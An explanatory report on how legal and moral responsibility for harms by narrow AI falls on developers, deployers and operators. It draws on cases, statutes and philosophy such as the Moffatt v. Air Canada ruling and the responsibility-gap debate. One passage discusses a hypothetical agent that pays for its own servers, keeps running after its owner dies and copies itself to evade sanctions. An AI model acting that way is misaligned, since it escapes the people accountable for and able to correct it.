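# When humans, not the AI system, are responsible for what a narrow AI system does

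## The systems, the people around them and the kinds of responsibility

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence built or used for one bounded kind of task. Driver-assistance features keep a car in its lane and brake behind slower traffic. Scan readers mark suspected tumours or bleeds for a doctor, hiring filters sort job applications, credit-scoring programs estimate whether a borrower will repay, and face-matching software compares a face on camera with photographs in a database. When one of these systems errs, the result can be a crash, a missed diagnosis, a lost job or the arrest of the wrong person. Lawyers and moral philosophers do not always agree on which person or organisation is then responsible, partly because "responsible" has several meanings.

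The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by 96 experts, defines narrow AI as AI "specialised to perform one specific task or a few very similar tasks". General-purpose AI, the kind behind today's chatbots, can do many different tasks, such as writing computer code, summarising a document or producing an image. Some AI that looks narrow still counts as general-purpose. Under the 2025 definition, a general-purpose model remains general-purpose even after someone adapts it to a narrower job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also classes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because people can adapt it to a variety of tasks.

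For questions of responsibility, how a system is used matters more than what it was originally built for. Suppose a hospital uses a chatbot's underlying model only to sort radiology referrals by urgency, and the model ranks a stroke patient last. The patient will want to know who chose the model for that job, who tested it and who was supposed to check its output. A purpose-built program would raise the same questions, so the model is narrow AI in the relevant sense when it is used this way.

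### Developer, deployer and operator

An invented case shows who is involved with such a system. A hospital buys a program that flags CT scans of the head that appear to show a stroke. One evening the program fails to flag a scan that shows a stroke. A radiologist looks at the scan, sees no flag and clears it. The patient goes home untreated and loses the use of an arm.

The firm that designed and trained the program is its developer. The hospital, which uses the program in its own work, is the deployer. The radiologist is the operator, the individual who uses or supervises the system while it runs. One body can fill two of these roles, as when a hospital trains a program on its own scans. Real supply chains are longer. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* lists data providers, developers of the underlying model, developers of the application built on it, hosting suppliers, users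 and the third parties whom the system affects.

Statutes use some of the same words differently. The European Union's AI Act, whose definitions appear in the European Commission's *Article 3*, uses "provider" for what this report calls a "developer". The term covers a firm that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name, as well as a firm that has somebody else develop the system and then puts its own trademark on it. A "deployer" under the Act is any person or body using a system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity, so a motorist who uses lane-keeping on a family trip is not a deployer. "Operator" in the Act covers providers, deployers, importers, distributors and a few others. An employed radiologist works under the hospital's authority and so would not ordinarily be an operator under the Act, but is one in the sense used for the stroke case.

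### What "responsible" can mean

In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) show how much the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" leaves unspecified. They adapt a classification by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart to distinguish being a cause of something, having duties that come with a role, being legally liable and being morally responsible. For the stroke case, a slightly different division into five is useful: causal responsibility, answerability, blameworthiness, the duty to compensate and criminal guilt. The first is a matter of fact, the next two are moral and the last two are legal.

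Causal responsibility is the easiest kind to have. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the result. The radiologist's clearance of the scan passes this test. On most accounts, so do the program's failure to flag the scan, the developer's choice of threshold for raising a flag, and the hospital's decision to buy the program. Being a cause is normally necessary for moral responsibility and for liability, but it is far from sufficient for either, since the patient's blocked artery also passes the test. NHS England has advised people who investigate patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" altogether because of its association with blame. Porter and colleagues reject this advice, arguing that investigators cannot learn how an injury came about without talking about causes.

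Answerability means that others may properly ask a person to explain and justify what happened. The patient can ask the radiologist why they cleared the scan, and can ask the hospital why it trusted this program. Either may have a good answer. If the radiologist read the scan with full attention and it did not yet show signs of stroke, that explanation is enough and no criticism follows. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, stresses that answerability is owed to somebody, here the patient, and gives this as a reason for wanting AI systems whose outputs people can explain. A patient who is told that the program did not flag the scan has little to assess if nobody can say why it did not.

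According to Porter and colleagues, a person to whom an act is morally attributable is blameworthy only if they also fell short of a moral duty, or of a standard of care that others could reasonably expect. In the stroke case, the radiologist is to blame if they glanced at the scan for only two seconds because there was no flag. If managers had set a reading quota that left two seconds for each unflagged scan, much of the blame shifts to them. Blame also depends on what the person is being blamed for, since a clinician can be responsible for acting on a program's output without being responsible for the threshold that produced it.

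The duty to compensate and criminal guilt are legal matters, and each can exist without the other or without blame. A court may order an organisation to pay even if none of its managers did anything wrong. Criminal guilt usually requires both forbidden conduct and a guilty state of mind, such as intention, recklessness or knowledge. But some regulatory offences require no guilty mind, and in English law causing a death through gross negligence can be a crime.

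The five kinds of responsibility can fall differently in a single version of the case. Suppose the developer's own tests had shown the program missing strokes at the back of the brain, but the developer left this out of the instructions. The hospital made sensible enquiries before buying. The radiologist read the scan properly, but the signs were faint. The developer, hospital and radiologist all helped cause the injury, and the patient may ask each of them for an explanation. Only the developer deserves blame. English law may still make the hospital pay first, and quite possibly nobody has committed a crime.

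### Control and knowledge

Moral philosophers usually state two conditions for holding a person responsible, now called the control condition and the knowledge (or epistemic) condition. Both go back to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, where an action must have its origin in the agent and the agent must not be ignorant of what he or she is doing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers generally treat each condition as necessary and the two together as sufficient for a person to be open to praise or blame. Some writers count three conditions because they separate a causal link to the outcome from the freedom to act otherwise, but the difference in counting matters little.

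How much control people have depends partly on their working conditions. A radiologist who can open any scan, take as long as it needs and ask a colleague for a second reading has considerable control over whether a stroke is missed. A radiologist whose software automatically closes unflagged scans has far less, even though both have the same job title and sign their reports.

The question of knowledge is harder. The radiologist in the stroke case believed the patient being cleared was healthy, and such ignorance normally excuses a person. On the usual view, it doesn't when the ignorance is the person's own fault. In the encyclopedia's example, a man presses what he thinks is a light switch, but it starts a treadmill, and the woman standing on it is thrown to the floor and breaks her arm. His mistake would seem innocent, except that he had thrown away the booklet explaining the controls without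 reading it. A radiologist who skipped the training session on the program's blind spots is in much the same position.

Philosophers disagree about how far back this reasoning goes. Michael Zimmerman and others argue that people are to blame for their ignorance only if it traces to an earlier choice they knew was wrong when they made it. On this view, a radiologist who skipped the training without giving it a thought would be blameless, as would many other careless people, so critics find the argument too generous. Many critics think a person can be blamed for ignorance if they could have found out. Negligence law fits the critics' view, since it holds people to what they should have known as well as what they did know.

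Neither condition is specific to AI. In the 1980s a computer-controlled radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses to six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) recounts how one operator had grown used to cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety, and so failed to notice when the machine was set to overdose someone. The operator was at the controls but had little idea what the messages meant. The overdoses also followed software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and exaggerated claims of reliability. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, concluded that it was hard to blame any single person. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Some fear that machines that learn could create a worse problem, a responsibility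 gap in which no human meets the conditions at all.

### Forms of legal liability

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty, and four terms recur in the cases. Negligence is liability for harm that a person caused by failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability applies without proof of carelessness. Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrong, usually an employer for an employee's. Product liability is liability for harm from a defective product. It is often strict, but a claim can also be based on negligence.

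In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* set out how existing law applies when AI causes harm that nobody intended. The statement is guidance and does not bind courts. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, notes that very few cases have reached court so far.

A claimant in negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care (the conduct that the law expects of a reasonable person or professional in the circumstances) and thereby caused a loss that was sufficiently foreseeable. The law firm A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the Taskforce uses a radiologist as an example. The radiologist owes the patient a duty whether reading the scan with AI or with the naked eye. The developer of the scan-reading tool may owe one too, if it knew or should have known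 that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would miss. The developer who kept quiet about strokes at the back of the brain fits that description. People can put a general-purpose model to so many uses that a claimant may struggle to show that the firm behind it could have foreseen this one. The difference between narrow and general-purpose AI therefore matters here, at least for the maker of the underlying model.

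If the hospital's employed radiologist was careless, vicarious liability requires the hospital to pay damages, however well it chose and trained its staff. The same doctrine cannot make the hospital liable for the program's own errors, because the program is not a legal person and cannot commit a legal wrong. But under English law a hospital also owes its patients a non-delegable duty, meaning one it cannot escape by giving part of the work to a contractor. On A&O Shearman's reading, an NHS trust could therefore be liable for a fault in a diagnostic tool it bought from a developer, even if it had taken all reasonable steps to keep patients safe, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

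*UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), by a second law firm, Clyde & Co, describes a harder version of the case, in which a clinician reasonably relies on a tool whose output is wrong and the defendant argues that the claim fails because there was no breach of duty. The two readings are consistent if the hospital's duty includes the care the developer should have taken. A careless developer would then put the hospital in breach even if its staff had done nothing wrong. If the developer was also careful, nobody may be liable to the patient in negligence.

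Product liability might fill that gap, but in England its reach depends on how the AI is supplied. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, and it generally covers AI only where the AI is part of a physical product. Clyde & Co suggest that radiology equipment with embedded AI might qualify, while a chatbot that a clinician consults might not. The stroke program could therefore fall under the Act if it came built into the scanner but not if the hospital bought it as software, even if the same code made the same mistake. The Law Commission, which reviews English law and recommends reforms, is looking at whether the definition of a product should change.

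Six tests can be used to decide whether a particular party is responsible, and law and morality do not give them equal weight. Causation is whether the party's act or omission contributed to the harm, and control is whether the party could have prevented it. Foreseeability concerns what the party should have expected, and fault is whether it failed to take the care the situation required. Defect is a property of the system, and a developer can be liable for it without having been careless. Assignment in advance can be checked by reading the rules alone, because a statute has already named the party who must answer or pay.

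## Why the AI system itself is not held responsible

Courts and most moral philosophers hold the people and organisations around an AI system responsible, even when, as in the stroke case, the program made the first mistake and a patient might well blame it. They require more than a causal role. For moral responsibility, they usually expect an agent to understand reasons, be able to answer for its conduct and be sensitive to sanctions. A court also needs a defendant with legal personality, the capacity to have legal rights and duties, and winning a case against a defendant with no assets is worth little.

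### How the stroke program measures up

Someone who understands reasons can see that a fact counts for or against an act, and can act differently because of it. A typical stroke program turns the brightness values in a scan into a score and flags the scan if the score passes a threshold. Its developer trained it by adjusting internal numbers until the scores matched the labels doctors had given earlier scans. The program tracks signs of a stroke, which are a reason to flag a scan, but nothing in it represents why a flag matters, namely that a person may lose the use of an arm. It also can't work out that the threshold is too high for a hospital whose radiologists are rushed. People decided how much worse a missed stroke is than a false alarm and gave the program their decision as a number.

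A scan-reading program that misses a stroke cannot answer for the error. Some of these programs highlight the part of the image that most affected the score, which helps a radiologist or an engineer explain an error, but a person must still give the explanation, accept criticism and promise to do better. A chatbot's model adapted to sort scans is a harder case because it can write a fluent justification and even an apology. But the justification may not describe how the model produced its output, and the apology changes nothing unless the hospital or the developer acts on it.

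*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) lists several purposes of sanctions, namely deterrence, satisfying people's wish for justice, taking a faulty system out of use, and reform. A hospital can take the stroke program out of use and its developer can retrain it, but neither step requires the program to be responsible, just as a garage can replace bad brakes without blaming the car. Deterrence does not work on the program because it has nothing to lose. The hospital that bought it and the developer that sells it bear the losses from a shutdown, and a penalty might change their conduct.

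Legal personality is different because a legislature can create it. Liebman (2026) explains in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that, on the dominant theory, a legal person is anything with legal rights or duties. Corporations, municipalities and ships already qualify. Software could qualify too if lawmakers chose, but the stroke program would still own nothing it could use to pay a patient.

An entity can be a legal person without being morally responsible for what it does. A newborn baby is a legal person and may own a house, but nobody blames it for anything. A corporation can be sued, but philosophers disagree about whether it can be blameworthy in addition to its managers. Making an AI system a legal person would therefore not show that it was morally responsible.

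### The chatbot in Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal about an airline that tried to deny responsibility for its chatbot's advice. The chatbot's only job was to help customers on the airline's website, so it counts as narrow for the purpose of deciding who is responsible.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, while booking a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought one-way tickets for $794.98 and $845.38, and applied for the reduced rate within a week of the first purchase.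 The airline refused to pay, though one of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this a "remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it appeared on a static page or in a chat window.

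Although Rivers rejected that argument, Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an inaccurate or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. Rivers found a duty of care because the airline was selling Moffatt a service. Relying on the chatbot was reasonable because customers had no reason to know that one part of the website was more accurate than another. The airline had to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees.

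Air Canada's argument would probably have failed even if the chatbot had been a person. An airline is ordinarily vicariously liable for what a call-centre worker tells customers, even though the worker is a separate person from the airline.

The decision offers little guidance on what counts as proper care in running a chatbot. Air Canada sent an employee to represent it and provided no information about how the chatbot worked, so Rivers inferred carelessness from the wrong answer and the lack of a good explanation. A better-prepared airline might have described how it tested the chatbot. The Canadian lawyer Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental development, since earlier law on automated tools concerned pre-programmed ones.

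### California's ban on blaming the AI

In 2025, California lawmakers took up the same argument in AB 316, a bill to rule it out as a defence. The California Senate Rules Committee's staff analysis, *AB 316* (2025), cites Moffatt as an attempt at this defence and repeats a press report that attributes the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline. Staff also conceded that there were no examples of a defendant succeeding with the defence. The Assembly approved the final text by 78 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and the law took effect on 1 January 2026 as California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*.

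Clause (a) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system, with varying autonomy, that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. A scan reader, a hiring filter and lane-keeping software all fit this definition. A timer that follows fixed instructions probably does not, because it infers nothing.

Under clause (b), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". In this report's terms, that covers developers, deployers and operators, as well as a firm that adapts somebody else's model. The text is not limited to businesses, so it would also apply to a radiologist whom a patient sued personally, although *California Tech Legislation Roundup* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) describes the law as a restriction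 on businesses. The clause applies to civil claims, not criminal trials.

Clause (c) preserves every other affirmative defence, including evidence on causation, foreseeability, or the fault of another person or entity. If the stroke patient sues the developer in California, the developer may not argue that the program learned on its own to overlook strokes and so bears the responsibility alone, but it may argue that the radiologist would have missed such faint signs with or without a flag. It may also try to show that no reasonable test would have revealed the weakness, or that the hospital had turned down the program's sensitivity.

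The boundary is less clear than the example suggests. A defendant may not plead that the AI acted on its own, but may offer evidence that nobody could have foreseen what it would do, and a good lawyer can often turn the first argument into the second. Opponents of the bill, TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared the opposite problem, that courts would read it as excluding all evidence about an automated system, even evidence relevant to causation or another party's fault. Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remain available.

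The section gives claimants no new right to compensation. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an earlier staff analysis, stresses that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case. The law firm Baker Botts describes accountability as shifting to those who built, modified or deployed the AI, which is too strong if it means that they automatically become liable. The Senate Appropriations Committee still thought that removing a defence might increase plaintiffs' chances of success and encourage more lawsuits. That would follow only if some defendants would otherwise have won by blaming the AI, and legislative staff knew of none who had.

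No reported ruling appears to have applied the section in its first eleven months, but the argument it targets is still disputed in court. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over harm involving its autonomous agents. Lansing (2026), in *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*, reports that the state, in its complaint, attacks the company's story of a "rogue" agent as a way to disclaim responsibility. The passages Lansing quotes rely on consumer-protection and public-nuisance law and concern far more general systems than a scan reader.

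### Philosophers who would count machines as agents

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders made the classic case for artificial moral agents in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They define an agent as something that interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so. They count it as a moral agent if its actions can cause good or evil, even if it has no consciousness, feelings or intentions. They think that people who insist on finding a human behind every harmful act will sometimes overlook the real source of the harm. In their view, the proper response to a bad artificial agent is to modify, isolate or delete it.

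This departs less from the usual view than it first appears, because Floridi and Sanders claim only that artificial agents can be accountable, meaning that they can be the source of a good or bad act. They separate this from being responsible in the sense that makes praise and blame appropriate. The stroke program is plainly one source of the patient's injury, and deleting or modifying it may be wise, but that does not show who deserves blame. A program whose developer stopped its learning before release may not even count as an agent on their definition, depending on how much detail one uses to describe its workings.

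Christian List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that an AI system could be responsible for what it does if it faced morally significant choices, could judge right and wrong, and had the control needed to act on those judgments. He compares such a system to a corporation, which many people already accept can be responsible for a decision even though it has no body or feelings of its own. One objection is that a corporation can recognise a moral reason only because the people inside it can. List's argument concerns what is possible in principle, so a critic would have to show that only humans could ever supply that ability.

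The stroke program does not meet List's conditions for responsibility because it makes no moral judgments, even though its outputs matter morally. List also proposes that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or some arrangement transfers liability to another party. A hospital using a scan reader would have to rely on the transfer of liability, so humans and their organisations would be liable.

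### Whether personhood would move responsibility or only money

The European Parliament brought the legal version of the idea to wide attention in February 2017 with a resolution on robotics. It asked the European Commission to consider a long-term status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would make the robots responsible for compensating for any damage they caused. The resolution also listed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund for consideration. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the next year, and in October 2020 the Parliament said that giving AI systems legal personality was unnecessary.

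Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, revived the case for AI personhood in 2025 on practical grounds. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can assign separately, so people might be able to sue an AI system without giving it a vote or believing it is conscious. Their main precedent is maritime law. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is in another country and hidden behind shell companies, so courts let a claimant sue the ship itself. If the owner does not appear and satisfy the claim, the court can have the ship sold. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could similarly seize an AI agent's operating funds or stop its software from running.

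Their main example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. They argue that requiring every AI system to have a human sponsor would not help in this case, because the sponsor would be gone. Even a living owner might escape liability by arguing that he or she neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent did. They admit that sanctions on software are easy to evade, because an agent could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as a company director can close an indebted firm and reopen under another name. Their remedies include registration, lasting digital identities and money that an agent forfeits if it misbehaves.

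Little of this carries over to a stroke program. The hospital knows which firm sold the program and where to find that firm, and the program has no bank account or independent existence. Leibo and colleagues themselves accept that the operator of an ordinary tool is normally responsible for what it does, or the manufacturer if the tool fails to work as specified. Claimants do face a real problem when an owner pleads lack of control, but a legislature could remove that excuse by making owners strictly liable, without making the system a legal person.

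The effect of legal personhood depends on whether the humans stay liable as well. Suppose a law made the stroke program a legal person with a fund of $1 million, presumably supplied by the developer or the hospital, and a court valued the patient's injury at $3 million. If both could still be sued for their own failings, the patient would gain an extra source of payment and could pursue them for the other $2 million. If the fund replaced their liability, the patient would bear the shortfall, and a developer that had concealed bad test results would lose no more than it had paid in. Leibo and colleagues draw on a Roman precedent for such a fund, the *peculium*, which a slave owner set aside for a slave's business dealings. It capped the owner's liability at its value.

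Either version would provide money, but not someone who can explain to the patient why the developer concealed its results. The people who concealed them would be just as blameworthy as before. Compulsory insurance could provide the same money without creating a new legal person. The California Senate Rules Committee analysis quotes the legal scholar Michael Duffy, who warns that AI personhood could allow those who have profited from AI to avoid liability for its consequences.

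Personhood could also increase a deployer's liability, which Duffy's warning leaves out. In English law, the hospital is not vicariously liable for the program's own errors because the program is not a person. If it became one and courts treated it like an employee, the hospital might have to pay for its mistakes even when every human had been careful. That would depend on rules that no legislature has yet written, including the standard of care for a program that reads scans.

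### State laws against AI personhood

Several American states have passed laws denying AI systems legal personhood. Idaho did so first, in 2022, in a law that also covers animals, inanimate objects and parts of the natural environment. AI was not the main worry behind the law. Liebman found that its sponsor had warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, a tree that owned itself and a brothel staffed by robots.

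Utah followed in 2024. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars governmental entities from granting legal personhood to artificial intelligence or recognising it as having any. Because the Utah Code (2024) defines personhood to include obligations as well as rights, the ban appears to stop a Utah court from treating an AI system as a person even to make it pay. In April 2026 Tennessee enacted a narrower measure, which FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) summarises as clarifying that "person" in the state's code does not include AI, algorithms, software, hardware or any type of machine.

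Counts of these laws vary. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) includes North Dakota among the states that have enacted one, but Liebman points out that legislators there removed the prohibition before passing the bill, leaving only a general definition of "person". The Regulatory Review article mainly criticizes these laws for having no expiry date and no procedure for reviewing the science. It suggests that a ten-year limit would stop companies from shifting liability onto software now and require legislators to reconsider the question later.

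The stated aim of some recent bills is to keep companies answerable. *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (Oklahoma House of Representatives, 2026) quotes one bill's sponsor as saying he wants to prevent the use of AI to "avoid accountability". The bill passed the Oklahoma House by 94 votes to 2 but seems to have gone no further, since *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (HPPR, 2026) reports that in June the sponsor hoped to bring back some of his ideas. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that Representative Adrielle Camuel is proposing to bar anyone from using AI as a shield from criminal liability, which California's section does not address.

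Denying personhood to an AI system does not by itself make any human liable. Idaho's ban would prevent the stroke patient from suing the program, but the developer and the hospital could still argue that they had taken all reasonable care. The Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act* would have barred AI systems from owning property or bearing fault, and made the deployer or user responsible for harm whether the system was "used as intended or misused". Under the same subsection, however, misuse by a user would not make a deployer liable without negligence or a design defect, and wrongdoing by the developer would not "impute liability to the developer", presumably a slip for "deployer". Ungovr's *Missouri* (2026), a guide to state AI law, does not list the bill among the measures that passed that year.

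## Whether learning systems leave no one responsible

Even if the stroke program cannot be responsible, that does not mean some human must be. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when a machine keeps learning after its maker sells it, there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible for the harm it causes. Most of his examples were narrow systems, including a lift controller, a program that looks for lung cancer and a robot dog.

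### The argument and its military version

Matthias begins with how responsibility normally passes from manufacturer to user. An operating manual describes what a device will do, and so hands control of it to the user. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to do that. A machine that changes its own rules during use upsets this arrangement, since no manual can describe what it will do next. Set out in steps, the argument is:

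1. Others can justly hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person has enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. When a machine keeps learning in use, neither its maker nor its operator has that control.
3. So nobody can justly hold any human responsible for what the machine then does.
4. Society will not give such machines up, so the lack of a responsible human threatens both its moral framework and the basis of legal liability.

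The lift controller illustrates step 2. It learns an office tower's traffic patterns by trial and error, and one day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which costs the business a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but the controller has to make errors while it learns, and the manufacturer could not have predicted this one.

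In a footnote, Matthias considers the reply that such errors are statistically predictable. Even if 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance, he writes, that does not rule out error, so it does not help settle who is responsible. How much force his argument has in the case of narrow AI depends heavily on whether he is right.

Robert Sparrow's 2007 article on "killer robots" applies similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. Sparrow argues that if such a weapon does something that would ordinarily be a war crime, neither the programmer, the commanding officer nor the machine itself can fairly be held responsible. Matthias thought that society could not do without learning machines, but Sparrow concluded that armies should not use these weapons at all. He reached this stronger conclusion by adding a moral premise, that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths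 in it. To kill when no one is responsible, he writes, is to "treat our enemy like vermin" (quoted in Königs 2022, *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*).

Sparrow's premise gives a reason to think a responsibility gap is wrong regardless of its effects, but that reason is hard to apply to a hospital. A hospital that adopts a program because it finds more strokes is not showing contempt for the patient whose stroke the program misses, even if nobody is to blame.

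### Four gaps instead of one

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) think this debate has focused on one kind of responsibility and one cause. They distinguish four gaps and point out that complicated organisations can produce them with little or no machine learning.

A culpability gap, which is the gap Matthias had in mind, exists when people contribute to a harm but all have a legitimate excuse. One example is a crash involving an automated driving system. One company makes the car, another supplies its digital systems, a third develops the machine learning, and data from other drivers changes how the car performs. The crash was avoidable, but no individual could have predicted or prevented it.

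In both accountability gaps, people fail to explain something they are answerable for. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic program may be unable to explain the diagnosis to a patient, which is a gap in moral accountability. Public accountability is the duty of officials to explain themselves to citizens. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's account of American states that used private contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits. When the systems made mistakes, some contractors could not or would not say why.

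An active responsibility gap arises before any harm occurs, when people do not recognise their duty to prevent it or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil that duty. Engineers at a firm that sells hiring filters might believe that unfair rejections are entirely the employer's concern. Soldiers might know the law of war but have too little training to comply with it when using a new weapon.

The distinctions are useful partly because they show that some of these gaps have little to do with the original argument. A doctor can be unable to explain a diagnosis that is correct and harms nobody. A state can require disclosure in its next software contract. The engineers are neglecting a duty, so they may well deserve blame, which is nearly the opposite of what Matthias described. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose to address all four gaps by designing for meaningful human control, a standard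 discussed later in this report.

### Replies to the argument

Königs challenges step 1, the claim that responsibility requires control and prediction, with an invented case. An engineer builds a highly autonomous vehicle and sends it out without trying to find or reduce the risks. After that, she can neither control it nor predict precisely what it will do, and it injures bystanders. Step 2 is true of her, yet she is plainly to blame. The control that matters is her control over how carefully she prepared, and she had that even though the vehicle later acted independently. A responsibility gap can therefore arise only where everyone took due care and nobody meant harm, and Königs complains that those who believe in such gaps have never specified a situation like this.

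Unpredictability alone is a poor excuse. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) reports an argument by Ezio Di Nucci that responsibility stays with whoever delegates a task. If hospital staff use a program to allocate scarce treatment by a weighted lottery, they are as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a suitably weighted board, even though they could not have predicted the result in either case.

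Johannes Himmelreich defines the responsibility gap more strictly, so fewer cases count. On his definition, which Königs quotes, a gap exists only if a human who had done what the machine did would have been responsible for it. If the signs of a stroke were so faint that a careful radiologist would have missed them too, the program's miss leaves no gap. Königs objects that whether a gap exists then depends on which human one imagines. Imagining a rested radiologist with ten minutes would give a different answer from imagining one who glances at the scan for two seconds.

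Daniel Tigard denies that the gap exists. He distinguishes several kinds of responsibility and argues that people can hold an AI system to account by imposing sanctions on it and correcting its behaviour. This loosens the requirements for a responsible party in step 1, but a developer can retrain the stroke program without treating it as responsible.

Other replies accept that gaps may exist but reject step 4, the claim that they are a serious problem. The usual worry is that people who cannot fairly be blamed, made to pay or punished will stop taking care. Königs answers that a gap excuses only people who did take care, so careless developers still face all three. This is convincing, but it assumes that others can tell careless developers from careful ones. A firm that keeps its test results secret may escape blame it deserves, but it is still responsible, so the remedy is better evidence.

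Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare AI with bridges, which occasionally collapse even though everyone involved took reasonable precautions. Society accepts this risk if it is as low as technically feasible and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that the comparison comes close to assuming what it should prove, because engineers know what reasonable precautions are for a bridge, but nobody has settled what they are for AI. Their reply is weaker for a scan reader, whose errors a hospital can count, than for a system with an open-ended task.

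Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Much of this dispute is about what "gap" means. Königs acknowledges that some writers define a gap as the absence of responsibility where there ought to be some, and says that on this definition his claim would be that gaps do not exist.

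*The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp 2023) argues that every supposed responsibility gap is one of two familiar situations. Either the harm was an accident and nobody deserves blame, or somebody deserves blame indirectly. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks 2024) explains indirect blame with the example of a drunk person who could not control their actions at the time but could have prevented them while still sober. Designers, manufacturers and regulators are in the same position if they could have acted earlier. This is another objection to step 1, because earlier control is enough for responsibility.

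They see the real problem as a control gap, where a machine has less control over its effects than it ought to have for the risk to be morally acceptable. People have a duty to close such gaps, for example through safety engineering or human supervision. A lane-keeping system that loses the road markings in heavy rain has a control gap before it has hurt anyone, and its developer can start work on it before anyone decides whom to blame.

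Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's two-way division is too simple in one respect, because a death may follow from five minor lapses by five people, each of whom deserves a little blame. They acknowledge in a footnote that one could define a gap by degree, so that a gap exists when the available blame is too small for the severity of the event. Such a shortfall is plausible in a hospital, but it comes from the number of people involved, not from machine learning.

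Some philosophers attribute the apparent responsibility gap to the word "responsibility" itself, because its several meanings share one model, a conversation in which one person asks another to account for an act. An AI system cannot take part in that conversation, so anyone who pictures it as the one who acted will find no one to answer for the act. The gap would disappear if they asked separately whether the developer gave adequate warnings and whether the hospital must pay. *Responsibility gaps and technology* similarly traces the problem to how people think about responsibility, while *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the concept with two more precise ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. Kiener even argues, in *AI and Responsibility*, that AI produces an abundance of responsibility.

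These writers are right that the separate questions are easier to answer, but separating them does not guarantee that each has an answer. Even if the developer, hospital and radiologist all behaved well, the injured patient would still need to know who will pay.

### How far the argument reaches for narrow systems

Step 2 concerns machines that keep learning in use. If a developer stops its scan reader from learning before sale and changes it only in tested updates, the program that misses a stroke in June is the same one the hospital tested in March. The program may still be opaque, because nobody can tell from a neural network's internal numbers which scans it will get wrong, but the hospital can run it on thousands of scans with known diagnoses and count its mistakes.

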